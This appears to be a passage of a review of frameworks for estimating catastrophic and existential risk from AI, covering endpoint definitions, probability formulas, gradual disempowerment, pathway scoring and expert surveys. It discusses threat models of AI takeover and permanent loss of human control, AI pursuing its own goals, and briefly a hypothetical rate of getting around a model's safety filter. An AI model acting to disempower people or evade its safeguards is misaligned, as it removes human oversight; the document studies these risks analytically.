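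### Why deaths cannot rank the endpoints

Four invented futures for a world of eight billion people show how little the death toll reveals.

| Future | People killed | Endpoint reached |
|---|---|---|
| A plague kills nine people in ten, and the survivors rebuild within two centuries | 7.2 billion | None |
| A war kills half of humanity and leaves the rest unable ever to rebuild | 4 billion | Irreversible collapse |
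| AI systems govern a prosperous world for ever, and nobody can overrule them | None | Permanent disempowerment |
| People stop having children, and the last generation dies of old age | None | Extinction |

The plague kills the most people and is the only one of the four that reaches no endpoint. Two disasters with the same death toll could lead to very different futures if only one left the survivors with their knowledge and ability to organise.

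The endpoints describe what remains possible, not how bad an outcome is. Someone who gives moral weight only to people who exist at some time might consider the plague the worst of these four futures. Sienicki and Sienicki do not rank the three endpoints, and their scheme provides no way to compare a recoverable disaster that kills billions with a loss of influence that kills no one. Anyone choosing between policies would still need to decide how much to value lives, future generations and self-government.

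### A formula with two branches

Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let *E* mean that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints. *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three, given that the catastrophe happens. The total existential risk is then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, that humanity would avoid every endpoint after 80% of such catastrophes, and that the chance of reaching an endpoint with no catastrophe is 3%. (All the numbers here are invented.) The total is

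0.10 × (1 − 0.80) + 0.03 = 0.05

or 5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula for extinction has nothing like the second term, because every extinction in their scheme passes through a global catastrophe. In this example the second term accounts for more than half the risk. Shelters and food stores that made recovery certain after any catastrophe would only cut the total from 5% to 3%. A forecaster who leaves the second term out, perhaps because nobody knows how to estimate it, has in effect set it to zero.

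*Q* can also mislead anyone who uses it alone to measure progress. Suppose that the 10% chance of catastrophe consists of an 8% chance of an ordinary disaster, after which humanity avoids every endpoint 95% of the time, and a 2% chance of a disaster whose cause stays active, after which it does so only 20% of the time. The risk from catastrophes is

0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.02

which matches the 80% average above. Now suppose that better safety engineering halves the chance of an ordinary disaster. The risk from catastrophes falls from 2% to 1.8%, but *Q* also falls, from 80% to 70%, because the catastrophes that remain are on average harder to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise judging a safety measure by its effect on the total.

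### Why the three avoidance probabilities do not multiply

We cannot calculate *Q* by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, because these outcomes are not independent given the catastrophe.

Imagine a hundred catastrophes. Ten kill everyone, four leave survivors who can never rebuild, and six leave a working society under permanent AI control. The other 80 reach no endpoint, so *Q* is 80%. But killing everyone also ends civilisation and human influence. Civilisation is therefore permanently lost in 14 cases and human influence in 16, which makes the separate chances of avoidance 90%, 86% and 84%. Multiplying them gives

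0.90 × 0.86 × 0.84 ≈ 0.65

The multiplication raises the apparent risk from 20% to 35% because it treats the ten extinctions as partly separate disasters. The ten extinctions fall under all three headings, so between 16 and 20 of the hundred catastrophes must reach an endpoint. *Q* must therefore lie between 80% and 84%, which rules out the answer of 65%.

Estimates from different studies are even harder to combine. One researcher may estimate the chance of avoiding extinction after a pandemic by 2100, and another the chance of avoiding disempowerment after a cyberattack, with no time limit. These estimates describe different catastrophes, so no formula could combine them into a single *Q*.

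### Decisive and accumulative risk

Many writers picture an existential catastrophe as a sudden event. Ord, for example, calls it "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis. In the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligence has access to everything that matters and grows stronger with every step, so nothing can check it. In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems do lesser harms in different parts of society. These harms aggravate one another and weaken society's ability to cope, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

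Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators to break into homes, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided and distrustful to restore order together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while each government struggles with its own crisis.

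Although the damage builds up gradually, this belongs in the first branch of the formula because blackouts and wars on that scale are a catastrophe. The earlier harms make such a catastrophe more likely and also reduce *Q*. In a society with trusted institutions and a stable economy, the same cyberattack might have caused a month of severe disruption followed by long, expensive repairs.

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also thinks researchers should stop treating existential risks and ordinary social harms as separate subjects, since social harms could lead to existential risks.

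She considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that a model which includes the interactions shows where to look for early warnings, while the story of a single superintelligence leaves them out. This is a good argument for monitoring, but it does not show that monitoring would work, and she lists identifying early warning signals as an open problem. A government could collect excellent data on job losses, scams and distrust without knowing how close it was to a collapse.

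### Gradual disempowerment

In the second branch, humanity reaches an endpoint without a catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how this could happen. It argues that people could lose control of their civilisation through many small, individually sensible decisions, even if no AI ever rebelled.

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument by explaining why large institutions serve people as well as they do. They give some credit to voting, strikes and consumer choice, but think a less visible reason matters more: economies, states and cultures have never been able to function without human work and thought.

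In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies pay people because they need workers, and make what people want because those workers spend their wages. If AI did nearly all the work, most of the money now paid in wages would by default go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

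States have also depended on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens because they need them less. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and had automated its police and army would need its citizens even less.

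*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more unusual argument about culture. Ideas and customs have spread through people, so those that ruined a community tended to disappear when it lost out to others. If AI systems produced, passed on and consumed most culture, a harmful ideology could spread without healthy people to carry it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, calls this "a great point".

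Competition would drive the loss of human influence. A company that insisted on human managers might lose to one that let AI decide faster and more cheaply, and a country that did not use AI might fall behind its rivals. People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant because of modern technology but have little influence over the states around them. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to feed themselves in a booming economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

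Only some of this belongs in the second branch, which covers worlds where nothing ever goes visibly wrong. Mass hunger, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of an automated economy, would itself be a catastrophe and so falls outside it. Voters might find the second branch's worlds the hardest to recognise as a problem, because incomes would be rising and public services improving while the loss became permanent.

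### Could people stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the institutions people still control to rein in the others would only shift the burden from one institution to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would lose the bargaining power they have as taxpayers, and the government would gain power over people who depended on its payments. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their growing profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

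This shows only that such a remedy could fail. Retired people already live largely on pensions and savings, and politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. But their votes count within a system that working people also support and that human officials and soldiers run, and nobody knows how well democracy would hold up without that support and labour.

A second objection is that if AI systems reliably obeyed their owners, shareholders and political leaders would still decide what the systems did, so the result would be extreme inequality among humans rather than the disempowerment of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough to keep people in control. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, even though they started out owning so much. Shareholders also need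 a state that enforces their property rights, and they need to understand their companies well enough to give useful instructions.

Ownership seems more likely to delay a complete loss of human control than to prevent one for ever. But the delay could be long, and for most people a world run by a few hundred owners might feel much the same as one run by AI. Sienicki and Sienicki do not say how widely influence must be spread among people for humanity to count as having it, so it is unclear under their definition whether such a world has reached the third endpoint.

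When Kulveit (2025) posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on a forum, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful and gradual loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy. But the aristocrats' descendants became citizens with the same vote as everyone else, whereas disempowered humans might have no share in power at all. Barnett's argument is strongest if the AI systems that took over had lives worth caring about and treated people well, and neither is certain.

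Losing relative power also need not mean losing the ability to get things done. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing AI systems would actively seize a great deal of power does not establish that humans would be left without any. The same applies to slow change. If human wealth doubled while the whole economy grew a hundredfold, people's share would fall by 98%, but they could still buy twice as much. Their control would depend on whether they could still make the decisions that mattered to them.

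In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues portray technology as driving history while society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. He says they describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. In Kasirzadeh's account, even resistance backfires, because governments respond to it with more surveillance.

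Jedlička expects people to react to what they believe AI will do, and their reactions could change the outcome. A rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause mass movements or a major social conflict before such AI exists. He calls such a break in society a "social singularity".

The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who explain why resistance might fail. For example, a government with advanced AI might predict a protest and stop it before it grew. But that describes a late stage. Earlier, people would still have votes, unions and human armies, and groups that are losing power have often fought to keep it. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were both executed after struggles over how much power a king should have. If Jedlička is right, forecasters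 should assign less probability to quiet disempowerment. They should assign more to futures in which people halt or reverse the process, and more to the first branch, because a violent struggle over AI could itself become a catastrophe.

### Whether societies recover

Both branches depend on whether people could undo what had happened, and the evidence on that is thin. Sienicki and Sienicki note that severe disasters in the past caused enormous losses without killing everyone or ending all hope of rebuilding, but that this does not guarantee recovery from a future disaster. Kasirzadeh considers the objection to her own theory that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity carried on. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

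She has explained why a collapse might spread, but not why it would last. When one society fell in the past, survivors could usually draw on others that still had their own food, knowledge and trade. A global collapse of connected societies might leave no such neighbours. However, modern survivors would inherit far more written knowledge and usable material than those of any earlier collapse. History has no example of a global industrial collapse to learn from.

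The record of past recoveries is even less useful as evidence about disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people have escaped from terrible regimes and ideologies, but they think this happened because those systems still needed people and eventually failed if they neglected basic human needs. For example, the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and they say that investment in education helped turn both into democracies after two generations. An AI-run state would not need to educate anyone. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the cause, these recoveries are evidence about humans ruling other humans and provide little evidence about a world in which human work has no value.

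Recovery is also harder if the cause of a collapse stays active. Suppose that in each century after a collapse, the survivors have a probability *r* of rebuilding and a probability *h* of dying out, and otherwise stay as they are. The probability that they eventually rebuild is

r / (r + h)

After a plague has died out, *r* might be 20% and *h* 1%, so the survivors would rebuild in about 95% of cases. If a hostile AI keeps destroying whatever they build, or automated industry keeps taking over their farmland, *r* might fall to 2% and *h* rise to 8%, which would reduce the probability of eventual recovery to 20%. No source gives real values for *r* or *h*. But an active cause both lowers *r* and raises *h*, so estimates based on disasters that ended by themselves would be too optimistic for one that continues.

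Survivors also need to be able to coordinate the people and equipment they have. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a society could keep its engineers, machines and knowledge but be unable to bring them together because communications had failed or nobody trusted official instructions.

### What nobody can yet measure

Sienicki and Sienicki state that they do not estimate any term in their formula. The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so it is correct for any values of those terms, and we therefore cannot use it to determine whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%.

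Anyone estimating these probabilities would first have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose AI causes a war that kills 20 million people, and the emergency powers governments adopt during the war lead to permanent disempowerment. This future counts as disempowerment with catastrophe if the threshold is 10 million deaths, but as disempowerment without catastrophe if the threshold is a billion. The total probability of disempowerment is the same under either definition, but two researchers who expect exactly the same events could publish very different figures for "disempowerment without catastrophe".

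Human influence is harder to define than a death toll. Sienicki and Sienicki represent it as a number between 0 and 1, but they do not say how to calculate it and warn that the scale is uncalibrated. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more concrete indicators, such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. All of these could rise without people losing control, and researchers have yet to find the tipping points beyond which the loss would become serious.

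Permanence is the hardest part to establish, because even centuries without recovery would be weak evidence for it. In the example above, one kind of collapse has a 95% chance of eventual recovery and the other has a 20% chance. The chance that survivors would still be alive after five centuries but not have rebuilt is about 31% for the first kind and 59% for the second. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely would, after seeing this outcome, be only about 66% confident of being in the worse one. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want researchers who predict no recovery by a certain date to report exactly that, and to claim permanence only if they can explain why no realistic route to recovery remains.

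They recommend studying smaller questions that experiments can answer, such as how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time to act, how often they then stop it, and how often an essential service recovers from a specified failure. For gradual disempowerment, a government ministry could run for a month without its AI systems to see whether its staff could still do the work. A successful trial would show that people could take the work back now, but not that they could do so in thirty years, after the last officials who remembered how to do it had retired.

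## Tracing a route from cause to harm and scoring it

Sienicki and Sienicki give no values for the terms in their formula. Other researchers have tried to make such values easier to estimate by dividing a route to catastrophe into steps. An assessor can then judge how likely each step is, identify where somebody could interrupt the sequence, and turn these judgments into a score.

### Describing a route

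*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes routes from cause to harm but doesn't score them. It covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. It labels each risk on seven dimensions, shown here for the two kinds of loss of control.

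| Dimension | What it asks | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI do harm by succeeding or by failing? | Succeeding | Succeeding, or variable |
| Entity | Do humans, AI or both cause it? | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Does it involve one agent or many? | One | Many |
| Linearity | Is the causal path direct, or full of feedback and knock-on effects? | Direct | Feedback and knock-on effects |
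| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved or spill over to others? | Stays with those involved | Stays with those involved |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one? | Direct | Direct, or variable |

*Chin's detailed discussion and summary table disagree about the competency and order of gradual loss of control, so both labels appear.*

The labels are meant to suggest safeguards. A company can guard against deliberate misuse by checking who its customers are, but this doesn't prevent harm that nobody intends. When the danger comes from many interacting AI systems, somebody has to map the interactions, because testing each system alone would miss the danger.

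Some of the labels are debatable. Chin says the harm from gradual loss of control affects only those involved, but someone who has never used AI could lose their job to it. Chin accepts that the dimensions are subjective and that others might be useful.

Chin also draws a flowchart of one scenario for each risk. The one for gradual loss of control begins with AI systems that are good at many tasks. People use them widely, and the systems displace workers, who can then no longer afford what they need to survive. In Chin's terms, the capable AI is the hazard, the displacement of human labour is the event, and people's loss of autonomy is the consequence.

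Safeguards are hard to apply at the start of this route because the hazard is also what people want from AI. Chin therefore focuses on later safeguards, which manage how AI enters society and make sure people can still meet their needs.

Which of these safeguards seems sufficient depends on which harm the route ends in. An assessor who looked only at poverty would call a guaranteed income a success, because it would break the last link by letting people without jobs still buy food. But Kulveit and colleagues argued that people who live on government payments lose bargaining power, so the same policy could do nothing for their autonomy or even reduce it.

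Chin cites the flash crash of 2010 as a precedent, which Critch and Russell also cited. The crash took minutes, but the shift to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. It is a good example of slow adoption leading to sudden failure, but a poor one of losing control for good, because the market recovered almost at once.

### Adapting a method from nuclear safety

Chin assigns no probabilities or severities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to supply both, using a method that became prominent during the Apollo programme. Nuclear engineers also use it. They list the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and estimate the probability of each, which shows them where an extra safeguard would help most.

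Engineers can often build such estimates from the failure rates of individual parts. Nobody can do this for a modern AI system, because it does not divide neatly into parts and may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues instead start from a list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access, and the parts of society or nature it could harm. For each item, assessors ask what could go wrong if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same.

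They then trace routes forward from an ability to the harm it might cause, and backward from a harm to the abilities it would require. In one forward example, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. The small harms add up, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, and doctors come to rely on them, until the health of whole groups suffers.

To estimate how likely a route is, assessors multiply the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The paper gives a simplified example:

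P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

Assessors put the likelihood of the harm in one of nine bands and its severity in one of six. A table then converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

| Likelihood | Marginal (1+ deaths) | Tragic (20+) | Severe (700+) | Devastating (40,000+) | Extreme (3.5 million+) | Globally catastrophic (500 million+) |
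|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
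| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Less than 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Likelihoods apply to a period that the assessors choose, such as one year or five.*

The severity thresholds are rounded running products of the Fibonacci numbers 21, 34, 55, 89 and 144, so 21 becomes 20 and 21 × 34 becomes 700. Each band is therefore wider than the last, which is meant to reflect how harm cascades through society. The paper doesn't show that harm grows in these proportions, and Wisakanto and colleagues say they chose the starting point to give practical thresholds.

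Deaths are only one measure of severity. The top band also includes a world in which "most humans cannot make enough to live", which is where Chin's route ends. The method can therefore classify some disasters that kill nobody at first, which Apollo Research's dollar scale handled badly. Most of the financial thresholds imply a value of $10 million per life, 200 times the figure Apollo used.

### What the bands hide

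Level 9 covers everything from a 10% chance of 3.5 million deaths to the certain death of all eight billion people. Expected deaths therefore range from 350,000 to eight billion, a factor of more than 20,000. The top severity band starts at the deaths of about a sixteenth of the world's population, so it includes both disasters with billions of survivors and extinction.

The table works better lower down, where it assigns level 6 to both a 1% chance of 700 deaths (seven expected deaths) and a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths (five expected deaths). However, the likelihood scale has a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, and the probability of a long chain of unlikely steps could easily fall in that gap.

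Wisakanto and colleagues defend broad bands by arguing that an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise. Their full record also keeps every scenario's severity, likelihood and supporting reasons, which a minister would need to see, along with the headline number, to distinguish two dangers with the same level.

That headline number is the highest level any scenario received. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because minor risks would dilute a serious one in an average. But a maximum doesn't add up separate routes to the same harm. Ten mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 500 million people, would each be at level 8, though their combined chance of 1 in 100 is level 9. Assessors could therefore lower the headline number by splitting one danger into ten more specific scenarios, without reducing the risk.

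### Long chains and linked steps

Each step added to a route multiplies its probability by a number no greater than one, so longer routes look less likely. The lower probability is correct for the exact route, but it can understate the risk of the harm, which may still come about another way if one step doesn't happen.

Errors also accumulate along the chain. Suppose assessors put each of five steps in the top likelihood band, which runs from 1 in 10 up to certainty. The product of the five likelihoods could then be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1, a range that spans five of the nine bands. Assessors would need much better evidence about the individual steps before the product was informative.

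A step may be much more likely than it looks if it has many chances to happen. Wisakanto and colleagues imagine a test in which attempts to get around an AI system's safety filter succeed 30% of the time. If attempts in real use had the same success rate and were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

An assessor who put 30% into the chain would be estimating the probability for one attempt, but the danger depends on how many people try and how often. The method therefore requires assessors to consider how many opportunities there will be for each step to occur during the chosen period.

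Steps can also be linked. In the medical example, hospitals that buy similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so a failure at one makes failures at the others more likely. As with lines of defence, the probabilities can still be multiplied if each one takes the earlier steps into account, but this is easy to forget. For groups of related routes, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events and the probabilities that connect them.

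They also guard against low estimates by using several assessors, who judge each scenario independently and then compare their reasoning if they disagree widely. The team keeps the highest estimate that holds up in discussion. This makes them less likely to overlook something, but the highest of several uncertain guesses will tend to be too high. The method therefore has one source of error that lowers scores and another that raises them, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

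### Estimating what has never happened

No AI catastrophe has reached the upper severity bands, so nobody can check the estimates against a record. Smaller incidents have been reported, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate them in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. These ratings could improve estimates for the early steps of a route, such as how often a certain kind of failure injures someone, but they cannot show how often such a failure would grow into a disaster that kills millions.

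Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn against relying only on the record of past events. They borrow the term "Lucretius problem" from the writer Nassim Taleb for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. They propose to keep moving events from the third group into the second.

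One team would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An organisation would combine these estimates with the record of real events, publish the result and commission another story. A US government programme already asks American insurers to do something similar for terrorism by estimating their losses from precisely described hypothetical attacks.

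The mathematics comes from insurance. If a type of catastrophe happens on average λ times a year and does average damage ξ, the expected loss per year is λξ. Analysts who do not speculate systematically may still think of some imagined catastrophes for themselves. If they take account of a particular type with probability π, they will on average underestimate the total by

(1 − π) × λξ

An analyst who never thinks of it (π = 0) leaves out the entire expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that speculation helps most in the early rounds, before other analysts start to notice the same dangers.

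This result is weaker than it looks, because the study measures the analyst's error against the estimate from its own process. It shows only that people who leave out imagined disasters get a lower total than people who include them. Whether the higher total is closer to the truth depends on how good the underwriters are.

Carpenter and colleagues recognise that the underwriters would have no "reality check". In their model, the underwriters' errors about the size of losses average out to zero, so they make the total less certain but don't bias it. But real underwriters might all share the same mistaken belief about AI. They might also be too anxious, and a frightening story could then lead a regulator to needlessly ban or delay a useful system. Carpenter and colleagues think this would be more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it.

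Their main protection is to keep the writers and the underwriters separate. People who have spent weeks making a story convincing may come to believe it, whereas an underwriter who sees it for the first time can decide that it is close to impossible. This seems better than having the same assessors invent a scenario and score it, as in Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook. But the separation works only if the underwriters know enough about AI to judge the story, and most people with that knowledge already have views about the danger.

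A detailed story can be useful even if the probability assigned to it is badly wrong. Carpenter and colleagues want stories to include at least one point where somebody could have prevented the disaster or reduced the losses. A government could prepare to act at that point without settling whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 0.01%.

The model in *Dark Speculation* deliberately covers only sudden losses, not risks that build up gradually. MIT's tracker rates one incident at a time, which MIT says misses harms such as labour displacement. Neither would help much with Chin's gradual loss of control, in which labour displacement is the central event.

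### Colours that call for action

A score is useful only if people know what to do about it. Turchin and Denkenberger addressed this in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017), which they wrote at about the same time as their grid of AI scenarios and which appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2018. They took the idea for their six-colour scale from the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. Each colour corresponds to a range of probabilities that a danger will cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and to a level of action that Tonn and Stiefel had proposed.

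| Colour | Chance of extinction within 100 years | Example | Matching action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Asteroid impact | Minor tax incentives and deployment programmes |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax, and public investment |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
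| Red | 10% to 100% | Failure to control AI | Rationing, population control and sweeping regulation |
| Purple | Imminent | A crisis about to start a world war | An economy organised around preventing extinction |

Turchin and Denkenberger made AI red because many researchers regarded it as the most serious existential risk, not because they had calculated a probability above 10%. A second table in their paper gives AI that does not share human goals a probability of 1% to 10%, which on its own would make it orange. But that table also lists it among dangers that could destroy all life on Earth, and their rules allow experts to raise a colour for severity or urgency, or to choose one when the probability is unknown. This flexibility makes the scale usable for AI, but readers cannot tell from "red" alone which of these considerations led to the choice.

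They defend wide ranges by arguing that small differences in probability rarely change what people should do. They say an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth would call for nearly the same response as one with a 25% chance. But on their own scale, 5% is orange, which calls for a vast research project, and 25% is red, which calls for rationing.

The actions also suit some dangers better than others. Rationing might help people through a global food shortage, but population control seems unlikely to stop a company from training a dangerous model. Purple is even harder to apply. Turchin and Denkenberger say AI would become purple if people could be sure that human-level or better AI would arrive within 100 years and would probably turn out badly. Experts still disagree widely about how likely a bad outcome is.

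*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting individual AI systems into tiers of expected harm and deciding in advance which safeguards and responses each tier requires. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that their own risk levels could help assign systems to such tiers, with consequences ranging from continued monitoring to a halt in deployment. A colour for AI as a whole gives nobody in particular a duty to act, whereas a company can halt a single system and a regulator can check whether it did.

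## What 272 experts and forecasting tournaments say about likelihood and severity

Turchin and Denkenberger chose a colour for AI without calculating a probability, and most other schemes also omit probabilities. Surveys of experts and forecasters can supply some of them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 dangers. Those who rated dangerous AI capabilities gave them, on average, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly. Part of the gap arises because the two studies defined catastrophe differently.

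### How the panel made its estimates

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This reduces the influence of famous experts and exposes disagreements caused only by somebody misreading the question. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

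The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories under seven headings:

- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use, from scams to weapons
- human–computer interaction, such as relying on AI too much
- social, economic and environmental harm, which includes competition between developers and failures of regulation
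- failures of AI systems themselves, such as pursuing goals that conflict with people's

This taxonomy mixes causes, such as competition, with harms, such as unemployment. It therefore covers a lot of ground, but its categories overlap.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

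| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
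| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian rule that is locked in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to the instructions that MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, published with the data. They made all their ratings twice, first assuming that companies and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks (*business as usual*), and then assuming that they would make sensible, cost-effective efforts (*pragmatic mitigations*).

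### The results

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five stayed above 10% even with mitigations.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
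| Environmental harm | 17% | – | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | More than 10% | – | 11% |

*Average estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm between late 2025 and late 2030.*

The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from the trade publication PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026). The category "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm an AI could do with abilities such as deception or hacking, whether the cause is a criminal, a misaligned AI or an accident.

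Mitigations cut the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half, but lowered the one for environmental harm only from 17% to 12%. This may mean experts think some problems are easier to fix, although Saeri and colleagues point out that a high estimate also has further to fall. They deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined a new treaty and another a few extra safety tests. The 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore not an estimate of what any particular policy would achieve.

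The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, which seems high for some of them. One panellist wrote that toxic content was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years unless something else also went wrong, such as widespread institutional collapse. The format may have raised these estimates, because people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may be reluctant to leave one almost empty.

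Saeri and colleagues also list the five "most severe" risks, ranked by average level of harm, with negligible counted as 1 and catastrophic as 5. False information is on the list with an average of 3.44, while environmental harm is not, despite its higher chance of catastrophe. On this scale, the step from severe to catastrophic is no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. A risk certain to do severe harm would score 4, higher than the 3 for a risk with an even chance of doing nothing or ending humanity. The percentages are more useful for readers who care mainly about the worst outcomes.

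### A million deaths, $100 billion or the end of humanity

The top level covers everything from a million deaths to extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times as many people. The experts had no way to divide their 21.5% among outcomes within that range, so one who expected a terrible pandemic and one who expected human extinction could have given the same answer.

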